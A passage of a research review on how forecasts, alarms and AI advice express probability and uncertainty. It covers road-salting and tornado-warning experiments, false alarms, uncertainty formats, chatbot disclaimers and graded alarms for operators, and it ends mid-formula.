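Each percentage comes from about 24 students who each made one decision, but gaps of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance. The students who were given a probability hardly reacted as the danger grew.

Their mistake was also worse than LeClerc's analysis implies. His threshold for special salt is $2,000/$12,000, or 17%, which compares special salt with no salt at all. But an ordinary freeze was practically certain with a forecast low of 6°F or less, so a sensible manager would spend $1,000 on ordinary salt anyway. Special salt cost $1,000 more and removed the risk of a $12,000 penalty, so the threshold should be $1,000/$12,000, or 8.3%. By that threshold, special salt was the right choice in every row of the table. When the chance of a penalty with ordinary salt was 31%, relying on it cost $4,720 on average, compared with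 $2,000 for special salt. Yet 71% of the students who saw that probability took the risk.

The plain forecast may have led students to the right decision because they overestimated the danger. A low of 3°F looks very close to 0°F, and without a stated probability, students may have thought the chance was well above 24%. The same error would have cost them money on a night when special salt wasn't worth buying.

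This experiment shows that giving people an accurate probability can make them much less cautious than giving them no probability. No group received advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a recommendation would have prevented this.

### Why students gambled

LeClerc offers two general explanations for why people gambled in his games. The first is prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses.

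In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. When one programme would save 200 for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% of participants preferred the certain one. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, 78% took the gamble. A decision about a precaution has this second form, because every option is a loss. But Kahneman and Tversky also found that the pattern tends to reverse at low probabilities, so the theory fits less well when the danger is unlikely.

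The second explanation is that people who learn about a rare event from experience, mostly of it not happening, tend to treat it as less likely than it is. This may be partly because some of them never see the event. If the chance of a freeze is 20% each night, about one person in three will see no freeze in five nights. Someone who reads "20%" and then sees five nights without a freeze may well trust that experience over the stated probability.

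These causes can explain why, near the threshold, students in every group skipped salt more often than they wasted it. They can't fully explain why students who saw a probability skipped it more often than the others, because all the groups faced the same losses and saw the same temperatures. A likelier cause is that students set their cut-off for salting too high. Those who named one put it at about 31% on average, far above the right level. A student who reads "20%" knows the risk is below her cut-off and skips the salt, while a student with only the forecast can't tell and sometimes salts out of vague worry.

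On the very cold night, most students ignored even a 31% chance, which a cut-off of 31% doesn't explain. False alarms can't explain much of it either, because the students had little experience of such cold within the game. Perhaps 31% looked small by comparison with the near-certain chance of an ordinary freeze, which appeared on the same screen.

In real life, severe dangers can warrant action at far lower probabilities than these. No player in the game had to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster justified a precaution, and the results give little reason to expect that people would do better at such low probabilities.

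### Telling people how unusual the danger is

One remedy is to compare the danger with its usual level. Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, suggested this because the probabilities of rare severe events are seldom high. LeClerc tried it in his rare-weather experiment by showing another group an odds ratio instead of the probability.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 24% chance of 0°F gives odds of 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32. On a typical winter night in the parts of Washington State that supplied the weather records, the odds were about 0.033. The first figure is roughly 9.5 times the second, so students read on the screen that the odds of such cold were 9.5 times greater than on a typical winter night.

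When the chance was 24%, 91% of these students bought the special salt, compared with 18% of those who saw the probability. The share of these students who bought it was also 91% at a 31% chance, but 65% at 17% and 41% at 10%.

LeClerc counts the purchases at 10% as needless precautions and concludes that odds ratios exaggerate small risks. But the threshold was 8.3%, so those purchases were sensible and the cold night doesn't directly test overcaution. The format's disadvantage is clearer on the other nights. Ordinary freezes are common in winter, so the odds were usually no greater than normal and students learned nothing from them. Decisions by students given odds ratios cost an average of $1,237 a night, compared with $1,156 for students given a probability. They also salted on 14% of the nights that didn't need it, compared with 8%.

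There is still good reason to expect overreaction, because an odds ratio omits the actual probability, which the cost-loss rule requires. Ten times the usual odds can mean a rise from 3% to about 24%, or from one in a million to one in 100,000. LeClerc gives the example of lung cancer, which is estimated to affect 1.25% of smokers and 0.22% of non-smokers. The nearly sixfold increase sounds alarming, even though a 1.25% risk sounds minor. Forecasters could state both the probability and the comparison, but LeClerc did not test them together.

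### Tornado warnings

A tornado warning from the US National Weather Service is a polygon on a map. Only people inside the polygon get the warning, although the chance of a tornado varies within it. Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, ran two experiments comparing the plain polygon with five formats that added probabilities. Joslyn, Savelli and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Color-Coded Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses*, presented early results from the project, in which Mechanical Turk workers did a computer task where they decided whether to take shelter.

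Whether probabilities improved decisions about sheltering depended on where the polygon's edge lay. When the polygon enclosed every place with at least a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions than people with the plain polygon where the chance was low, and more where it was high. Overall, the two groups did equally well. When the edge lay at about 30%, people who saw probabilities made better decisions overall.

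Qin and colleagues also interviewed people with experience of tornadoes, who said they would not take shelter at a 10% chance but would look for more information and share it with others. Taken with the road-salting results, this suggests that probabilities help most when the probability at which people should act is close to the one at which they would choose to act. At a 10% chance, some people seem to take shelter if they get a plain warning but not if they know the probability.

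Fields (2025) found a similar split in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma. He randomly assigned 347 people to see three simulated warnings, either traditional or probabilistic. On average, those who saw traditional warnings rated a tornado as more likely and more severe, and reported stronger intentions to protect themselves. Fields concludes that probabilistic warnings raise the sense of threat in the places most at risk and lower it farther away. Some people farther away have no need to shelter, so a lower average is a failure only for those whose small chance of being hit still justifies a few minutes in the basement.

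*Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) seems to offer stronger support for stating probabilities. It surveyed 718 people by mail and 403 online about how they would respond to different tornado warnings. Online, 59% said they would take some protective action at a 10% chance of a tornado within ten miles. By mail, 60% said so at a 20% chance, the lowest that survey offered. Ugarov estimates that, compared with present warnings, probabilistic ones would reduce deaths and bring a net benefit of $76–139 million a year, based on such answers, casualty records and the value of people's time.

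The answer depends heavily on what counts as protective action. Ugarov counts looking for more information, arguing that most people take shelter once they know a tornado is close. He cites a survey of an Oklahoma City neighbourhood hit by a tornado, in which almost 90% of residents eventually took shelter in interior rooms or left. Another survey, conducted after the 2011 Alabama tornadoes, found that many people watched the news and the sky and started sheltering only when the tornado was a minute or two away. Such surveys can't include the people who died. Waiting that long also leaves no time to correct a mistake, and someone in a mobile home may need time to drive to a safer building.

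Even Ugarov's figures give some cause for concern. More than 90% of respondents said they would take some action after a standard tornado warning, which he estimates implies about a 35% chance of a tornado within ten miles. When the stated chance was 20%, 60% said they would. Some of that drop is reasonable because the danger is smaller, but the survey can't show how many of the remaining 40% would have been right to act.

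### Do false alarms cost lives too?

Leaving out the probability doesn't guarantee that people will obey a warning. LeClerc cites an official survey in which only 33% of respondents in New York City's low-lying Zone A had evacuated as Hurricane Sandy approached. Issuing warnings when the probability is low also produces many false alarms, which could make people slower to act when a tornado comes.

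Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used US records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. They estimated that the fall in the national share over those years reduced deaths by 4–11%.

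In a single experimental session, a plain warning looks better than one with a probability when the chance of danger is 10%, because it persuades more people to take shelter. But if it also teaches them to ignore later warnings, one session won't measure that harm. Bolton and Katok's players were less affected by past errors when they saw a probability, which gives some reason to think that a number could limit the harm, though nobody has shown this for tornadoes.

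An alternative is to raise the threshold for warnings, which US forecasters have tried. In 2017, The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they were missing more tornadoes and giving residents less notice after adopting a higher threshold. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But he and Sutter had earlier found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

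Later survey research casts doubt on the idea that false alarms make people complacent. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) drew on four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States. The actual share of tornado warnings in a county that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and it did not match residents' estimates of that share. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to the paper, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

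Fields likewise found little fatigue with warnings among his participants. These results are hard to reconcile with the casualty study unless people misreport what they do or false alarms affect them without their noticing. The regression may also have missed some feature of the areas with many false alarms that made their tornadoes deadlier. The casualty study counts actual deaths and injuries, while the surveys come closer to measuring the behaviour that is supposed to cause them. Together, they make it plausible but far from settled that false alarms cause harm.

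### What weather services publish

US tornado warnings still show the public a polygon without probabilities. In 2025, Fields wrote that the static polygon was in use and that a project called Threats in Motion was being tested. It would mark higher and lower probabilities on the map, and researchers are investigating whether the warnings could update as a storm moves.

Meteorologists already use wind-speed probabilities from the US National Hurricane Center and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to issue official hurricane warnings for specific places, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026). The paper's AI system calculates similar figures, such as the chance that winds at a given location will exceed 64 knots.

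Everyday forecasts have gone further in giving the public numbers. *Have You Noticed Something New in the Forecast?*, from DRI, a research institute in Nevada, describes forecasts that give the percent chance of a hard freeze or excessive heat. It also points forecasters to official guidance on tailoring probabilities to a community's needs. Olman and Jeglum (2023) report in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* that the National Weather Service has been asking its regional offices to use more probabilistic information.

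In Britain, the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026) presents research in which Ken Mylne, one of its science fellows, argues for the same shift. Forecasters there run a weather model many times to see how much the results differ, but Mylne says they have often treated these runs as a supplement to a single main forecast. He wants them to focus more on the full range of results, so that the public gets the information about uncertainty it needs to make better decisions.

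## How should uncertainty be expressed, and does admitting it cost trust?

A weather service that publishes uncertainty has to choose a form for it, such as a word, a colour, a percentage or a range. People can misread any of these, but they misread some more often than others. Many advisers also worry that admitting any doubt will make people less willing to listen.

### Words

Words are easy to read, and some people prefer them to numbers, but they carry little information. In research that Grounds reviews, people took "likely" to mean anything from about 50% to 100%, and "possible" to mean anything from 0% to 100%. A road manager who should salt at a 17% chance of freezing can't tell from "a freeze is possible" whether to salt tonight.

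### Five formats and forty storms

*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) compared numbers, colours and official warnings in a tornado game with 489 students at the University of Washington. Each student faced 40 storms and received seven forecasts as each approached. After every forecast, the student could shelter, decide not to, or wait for the next forecast. Sheltering cost 303 points at the first forecast and rose to 447 by the seventh. Waiting was free at first and later cost 20 points each time. Students who had not sheltered lost 1,500 points if the tornado hit their home. Students earned a dollar for every 1,500 points they had left above a set balance.

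The chance of a hit ranged from 0% to 40%. Depending on their group, students saw one of five displays:

- the exact percentage
- a range (0–12%, 13–24% or 25–40%)
- a green, yellow or orange bar for the same three bands
- both the bar and the range
- a "watch" for the middle band, a "warning" for the top band and nothing for the lowest

The researchers set the bands so that the best choice was to stay home in the lowest, wait in the middle and shelter in the highest. They also told the last group that a warning meant sheltering was advised. That group therefore had advice that suited the game's costs perfectly. The groups with colours or ranges in effect had such advice too.

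After each forecast, students marked how likely a hit was on a line from "impossible" to "certain". On a second line they marked how severe the damage would be. The researchers had explained that all the storms had the same wind speeds, so the severity ratings should not have changed.

| Format | Overestimate of likelihood when the true chance was 25–40% (points out of 100) | Typical variation in a student's severity ratings (points out of 100) |
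|---|---|---|
| Watch or warning | 34 | 15.4 |
| Colour | 42 | 18.5 |
| Colour with range | 34 | 16.0 |
| Range | 25 | 13.5 |
| Percentage | 18 | 13.5 |

Students overestimated the danger even when the screen showed the exact percentage. Some of this overestimation may have occurred because the line had no numbers on it, so the differences between formats are more informative than the size of the errors.

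Percentages also led to the best decisions. Students who saw them fell short of the best possible choice by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for ranges, 5.8 for colours and 6.7 for watches and warnings. Percentages were statistically significantly better than colours and than watches and warnings, but all the shortfalls were small compared with the cost of sheltering.

Students shown watches and warnings sheltered in 37% of storms, and those shown colours in 36%, compared with 26% for those shown percentages. By the game's scoring, the additional sheltering was mostly a waste. A public official who puts a higher value on a life than the one used in the game might welcome it, but the students sheltered more because they greatly overestimated the danger. People who shelter for that reason may feel misled when most of the tornadoes miss.

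Students rated their trust after learning what each storm had done, and their ratings partly fit that concern. Trust averaged 50 out of 100 with percentages, 43 with colours, and 50 with colours plus a range. However, trust was not significantly higher with percentages than with watches and warnings.

One drawback of percentages was that students who saw them made their final choice about a third of a forecast later than was ideal. Students who saw watches and warnings chose about a third of a forecast too early. The delay hardly matters in a game, but it could matter when a tornado is minutes away.

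Gulacsik and colleagues found that people can do better with a percentage than with ideal advice, even when the percentage keeps changing. Their experiment can't show whether people would do better still with both, because no group saw a warning together with a percentage. They name testing the combination as a useful next step.

### Reading a likelihood as an amount

Colours caused the most confusion between a tornado's likelihood and its severity. Weather maps often use colour to show heavy rain or strong wind, so students may have read orange as a sign of severity even though the researchers had told them it stood for likelihood. This mistake is most dangerous when a violent storm has a small chance of hitting, because a resident who sees green may conclude that the storm would do little damage if it came.

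The confusion extends well beyond colours. Psychologists call it a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a statement about what might happen for one about what will. Gulacsik and colleagues describe two examples from earlier research. In one, a bracket showed that the overnight low would probably fall between 35°F and 42°F. Some people read 35°F as the night's low and 42°F as the day's high. A road manager who did so would take 35°F as a definite forecast of the low, although the night could be colder.

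The other example is the cone on hurricane maps that shows where the storm might travel. Many people think it shows how far the winds will reach. Someone just outside the cone could feel safe even though a storm inside it could bring dangerous winds to their street.

One explanation is that a likelihood requires people to keep several outcomes in mind, while an amount requires only one, so they answer the easier question. Plain percentages don't fully prevent this. Research that Grounds cites found that some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the time, and others that it will rain over 30% of the area. Saying that it rains on 30 out of 100 days like this one makes the meaning explicit. In the road-salting game, though, such frequencies have done about as well as percentages, probably because "chance of freezing" is harder to misunderstand.

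### Who can use the numbers

Percentages might still confuse people who find numbers difficult, in which case those people might do better with plain advice. Grounds tested this by measuring numeracy, or skill with numbers, among people playing the road-salting game.

Her online participants answered seven questions on probability after the game. Those with higher scores made better decisions, whether they had seen a probability, advice or only the forecast temperature. Numeracy therefore seems to help with making the decision as well as with reading the forecast. It did not stop people from skipping salt when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold. Education was not a good substitute for the test, since participants with degrees scored no higher than the others, and more education went with worse decisions among those who saw a probability or only the forecast temperature.

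A second experiment is more useful for judging advice paired with a probability, because Grounds included all four displays and paid students according to how well they played. She recruited 421 students and analysed the results of 339, excluding most of the others for careless answers on a memory test. Their decisions cost an average of $1,021 a night with advice and a probability, $1,051 with the probability alone, $1,096 with advice alone and $1,100 with only the forecast. Students did significantly better with either display that included a probability than with either that did not. Grounds did not report a significant difference between the pairing and the probability alone.

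She did find that adding advice to the probability led students to skip fewer precautions just above the threshold. She notes that earlier road-salting studies had found the same.

Numeracy predicted the quality of decisions only among students who saw the probability alone. None of the abilities that Grounds measured predicted how well students did when they saw the probability with advice. The advice may have helped less numerate students catch up, which would be a strong argument for including it, but the evidence for this is weak. Numeracy also did not predict decisions among students who saw advice alone or the forecast alone, and students at one university probably differ less in numeracy than the public does. There is firmer evidence, from all three of her experiments, that seeing a probability did not seriously harm any group.

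### Chance and missing knowledge

A single percentage doesn't show why a forecast is uncertain. A forecaster may give a 20% chance of freezing because the weather depends partly on chance, or because the nearest weather station is broken. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but usually not aleatoric uncertainty.

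Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people treat AI advice differently depending on the source of its uncertainty. In their first experiment, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses. After each estimate, they saw a price range from a simulated AI system and could revise their answer. Half of them learned that the width of the range reflected chance, and half that it reflected gaps in the system's knowledge.

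The researchers measured how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range. Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

People gave the advice less weight as the range widened. This was reasonable, because the researchers had placed the centre of wider ranges further from the true price. The drop looked steeper when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge than when it came from chance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

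A second experiment, with another 80 people, gave half of them a single range. The other half also saw separate labels for the two kinds of uncertainty, chance and missing knowledge, from "very low" to "very high". The labels did not significantly change the average weight people gave the advice, which was 0.45 with the labels and 0.48 without them. Among people who saw the labels, the weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. Again, people did not respond significantly differently to the two kinds. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the labels rejected the advice outright more often when uncertainty was high, though the evidence was clearer for chance than for missing knowledge.

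Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with help from AI, and did find a difference. Stating either kind of uncertainty made people use the AI's predictions less than stating none, and uncertainty due to chance had the larger effect. This reverses the weak pattern in the first house-price experiment, so it is still unclear which kind people take more seriously.

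The distinction matters most when a manager has time to investigate. Calling someone near the broken station could change her decision, but a call can't resolve the uncertainty if the night is truly unpredictable. Holstein and colleagues didn't let participants gather more information, so their experiments didn't test the labels in the situation where they would be most useful.

Ranges can also express doubt about a probability itself, such as a 13–24% chance of a tornado. Students in the tornado game understood these ranges about as well as exact percentages, and their decisions were not significantly worse. This is encouraging for forecasters who can't honestly give a single figure. But in that game, one range ended and the next began exactly where the best decision changed. A range of 10–30% would be harder to use if the best decision changed at 17%.

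### Marking doubt inside an answer

A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and some may be much less reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, examined whether it helps to show users which claims those are. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open an answer's links or search the web before deciding whether to accept it.

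A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty estimate, and another quarter saw one score for the whole answer. The third group saw the answer as a diagram of arguments for and against its main claim, with a score for each. The researchers call these scores relation-level uncertainty. The last group saw the answer with its less certain words highlighted in red.

Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67%, without any estimate, to 73%. Agreement rose for correct answers (from 83% to 89%) but also for wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). The highlighting apparently made the answers more persuasive without helping people tell which to believe.

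The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no estimate. One participant's reason was that the tool already summarised "all key information". A neat layout of arguments for and against may feel like an independent check, although it comes from the same system as the answer.

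People with the diagram searched less, but their searches were better targeted. They searched for 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so some of the checking they gave up may have been unnecessary. Accuracy still did not differ significantly between groups, ranging from 62% to 66%.

The experiment doesn't show which feature reduced checking, because the formats differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. The diagram also added arguments and a new layout, and the scores came from different methods. The result is still a reason for caution when designing aids for precautionary decisions, because a display of uncertainty can discourage people from looking at other evidence, which may be the only way to catch wrong advice.

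### General disclaimers

Most chatbots express uncertainty with a single line such as "AI can make mistakes". The same line appears under every answer, so it has no discrimination, meaning it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The aid that shows a 25% chance of freezing every evening has the same problem.

A fuller warning can at least change attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on health chatbots with 500 American adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 read cards about particular risks, with examples of poor answers. Some cards described general risks and others described risks specific to health, and some participants also read about how chatbots produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

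Trust in the chatbots averaged 3.1 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.7 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining the causes of errors made no significant difference. Yet people who had read the cards were no more confident than the comparison group about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions (3.9 versus 4.0 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

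The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI, and with lower confidence among those who said they didn't enjoy analytical thinking. They also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for companionship.

Lower trust is an improvement if people trusted the chatbot too much, but it does not help them identify which answers to doubt. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and did not ask participants to separate good answers from bad ones. Their experiment also had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect.

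### Does admitting doubt weaken advice?

Advisers have some reason to fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. People often assume that a confident adviser knows more, and may prefer an overconfident adviser to an honest one when they can't easily check who was right. A weather service that forecasts a 20% chance of a storm might lose its audience to a neighbour who says there won't be one.

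Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found the opposite, though the effect was small. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned money for accurate predictions. Ten studies were about sports results, one about COVID-19 deaths and one about other people's preferences. Participants made their own prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most studies, they chose which of the two to submit. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points.

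In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often, or gave it more weight, when it came with an interval. The difference was about three percentage points in the sports studies and was statistically significant in half of them. It did not depend on whether people had seen the adviser's earlier results.

The result did not depend on the quality of the advice either. In two of the studies, some or all participants received random predictions that were worse than their own, and adding an interval did not discourage them from using the predictions. This makes the result less reassuring for safety, because intervals seem to make advice slightly more persuasive whether it is good or bad.

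Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval may work by showing people whether their own guess is reasonable. The house-price experiments fit this idea, since people whose first estimate fell inside the AI's range moved much less towards its centre than people whose estimate fell outside. The idea also explains why an interval can make advice more persuasive, while a very wide one makes people ignore the advice. Asrzad and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this idea, because their participants used predictions less when they saw any uncertainty. Naming a reason for the doubt may draw more attention to it than an interval does, but nobody has compared the two directly.

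*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect of stating uncertainty on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 found no significant effect in either direction. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

Those experiments measured trust in the source, which can stay the same even when people become more or less likely to follow its advice. In the road-salting games, adding a probability to the forecast has often raised trust in it slightly. Grounds's online participants rated their trust at 3.2 out of 5 when the forecast came with a probability, and 2.7 when it came with neither a probability nor advice.

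Most of the experiments in the review used invented situations with no real communicator, which is the larger gap in this research. Dries and colleagues also found that some comparison groups read a claim of certainty, while others read nothing about uncertainty. An adviser who has always claimed to be certain may lose more trust by admitting doubt than one who has just not mentioned it.

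## Do confidence signals help operators who act on alarms and recommendations?

Pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers may have only seconds to act on an alarm, and many alarms are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that well over half may be false in some systems that warn controllers about aircraft on converging paths. An aid that showed how likely its alarms and recommendations were to be correct could help operators choose which to act on. Such signals often change what operators do, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they improve decisions.

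### Pilots and icing

The most encouraging result comes from a flight simulator study of icing, which can make an aircraft stall, or suddenly lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, asked 30 instructor pilots to fly 28 approaches each with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other half saw a graph of the aid's confidence on the current approach and the few before it.

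Pilots who saw a graph of the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price's 2012 Clemson University dissertation, *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that the pilots without the graph made about twice as many errors on the main task. They also followed the aid more often when they shouldn't have, especially when they were busy. The graph therefore seems to have reduced automation bias.

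Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many pilots used the graph simply to reject advice whenever confidence was low. This worked because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so a pilot who rejected all the low-confidence advice rejected three wrong recommendations for every right one. But rejecting correct advice is a form of disuse, and the strategy would do more harm than good with an aid whose low-confidence advice was usually right.

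The graph may also have drawn the pilots' attention away from other tasks. They had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and all of them missed it, with or without the graph. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph was no extra burden. Price objects that because every pilot missed the failure, the test can't show which display takes more attention.

### Alarms with more than two levels

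An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, has at least one level in between. For example, it might show a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one. Operators can then see from the colour roughly how likely a fault is, without having to read a number.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm system with a graded one among people who were also doing another task. Both systems issued alerts at the same threshold. The ordinary alarms were right 43% of the time. The graded system divided these alerts into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time. People responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms, 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. With the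 graded system, they reported more trust and did better on both tasks.

Some people could also check alerts against the raw data. This improved their handling of alerts with both ordinary and graded alarms, but it hurt their other work only with the ordinary alarm, probably because an ordinary alarm doesn't show which alerts are worth checking. People did best when they had graded alarms and could check the data.

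The response rates also suggest that the graded system could lead people to miss more real problems. If people couldn't tell real problems from false ones within each colour, they would have responded to about 64% of the real problems with the graded system, compared with 70% with the ordinary alarm, while making about half as many unnecessary responses. The graded system would then be better if the two mistakes were about equally bad, but on these rounded figures it would be worse if a missed problem were more than about eight times as bad as an unnecessary response.

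*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) then tested whether still more levels would help. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students worked out orders for chemicals while watching 100 containers go by, about 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not inspect it. Every system flagged 68 containers.

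| System | Alert | Number shown | Share that were right | Number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| One warning level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| One warning level | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Two warning levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two warning levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Two warning levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with two warning levels and the most with the ordinary alarm. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults they failed to repair did not differ significantly between systems, and Wiczorek and colleagues stress that these errors matter more for safety than unnecessary repairs.

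The scoring may partly explain this. Students lost two points for any wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or ignored a faulty one, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was at least 50% likely, and they were right to ignore the yellow warnings. In a plant where ignoring a fault cost ten times as much as a needless repair, the threshold would be about 9%, and even the warnings that were right 18% of the time would justify a response. The experiment doesn't show whether operators would then start responding to yellow warnings.

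Wiczorek and colleagues also caution that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Students with two warning levels acted on most of the red and amber alerts and almost none of the yellow ones, as if they were using such an alarm.

Still, graded alarms have one advantage over a higher threshold. The yellow message said only that the product's molecular weight was "potentially too high", so a good container doesn't prove it wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey therefore expected people to forgive false warnings more readily than false alarms. Similarly, Bolton and Katok's players were more forgiving of past errors when the advice came with a probability.

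### Finer grades that added nothing

Graded information should be most useful to people who have evidence of their own. Suppose an operator has to say whether an image contains more blue dots or more orange ones, and her own impression favours orange by odds of 3 to 1. If an aid favours blue by 39 to 1, the combined odds are 13 to 1 for blue, and she should follow the aid. If it favours blue by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 2 for orange, and she should keep her own answer. If the aid reported only "blue", she could not tell these two cases apart. These calculations assume that each colour is the right answer equally often and that she and the aid make their errors independently.

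Bartlett and McCarley tested three formats for graded information in this kind of task, and none helped people use the aid better than a plain answer did. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), the aid was right 93% of the time, and some participants also saw a numerical rating of the strength of the evidence. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), they tested odds, such as 39 to 1, and percentages.

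People told the colours apart better with the aid than without it, according to Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*. But they did far worse than they could have by combining its evidence with their own. Their results came closest to those of some of the least efficient strategies that Bartlett and McCarley modelled, whether the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one. They apparently lacked a good method for combining the two sources of evidence, and a more detailed display doesn't supply one.

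Price's own experiment also found no benefit. People used an aid to choose a prescription drug plan, and Price varied how the screen showed the aid's confidence, in one case with facial expressions. People who saw the aid's confidence did no better than people who didn't, and trusted the aid no more. Choosing a drug plan is very different from flying in icing conditions, but Price included a comparison group with no confidence display, which she says earlier studies lacked.

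General information about an aid's errors may not help much either. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that telling people how many false alarms to expect did not significantly improve their detection in a mine-detection task.

### Shifting behaviour without improving it

Tatasciore and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, because they used accurate confidence labels and explained them to participants. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle, and students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other. They then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

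The aid was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time. The labels were perfectly calibrated, since 45 of the 50 high-confidence recommendations and 30 of the 50 low-confidence ones were right in each block of 100 missions.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
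|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| Students with labels, "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| Students with labels, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

Students paid attention to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide, reported a heavier workload and rejected more of the advice, both right and wrong. Overall, though, they performed no better than students without labels. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the aid but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues measured this ability with d′, which was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without.

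A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose an aid makes 100 low-confidence recommendations, each a choice between two options, and 65 are right. The low confidence ratings lead people to reject 20 more of the recommendations than they otherwise would, without knowing which are wrong. On average, they lose 13 correct answers (20% of 65) and gain 7 (20% of 35), a net loss of 6.

More generally, let q be the share of low-confidence advice that is right, and r the extra share that people reject. For each recommendation, they gain r × (1 − q) and lose r × q, so the net change is:

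r × (1 − 2q)

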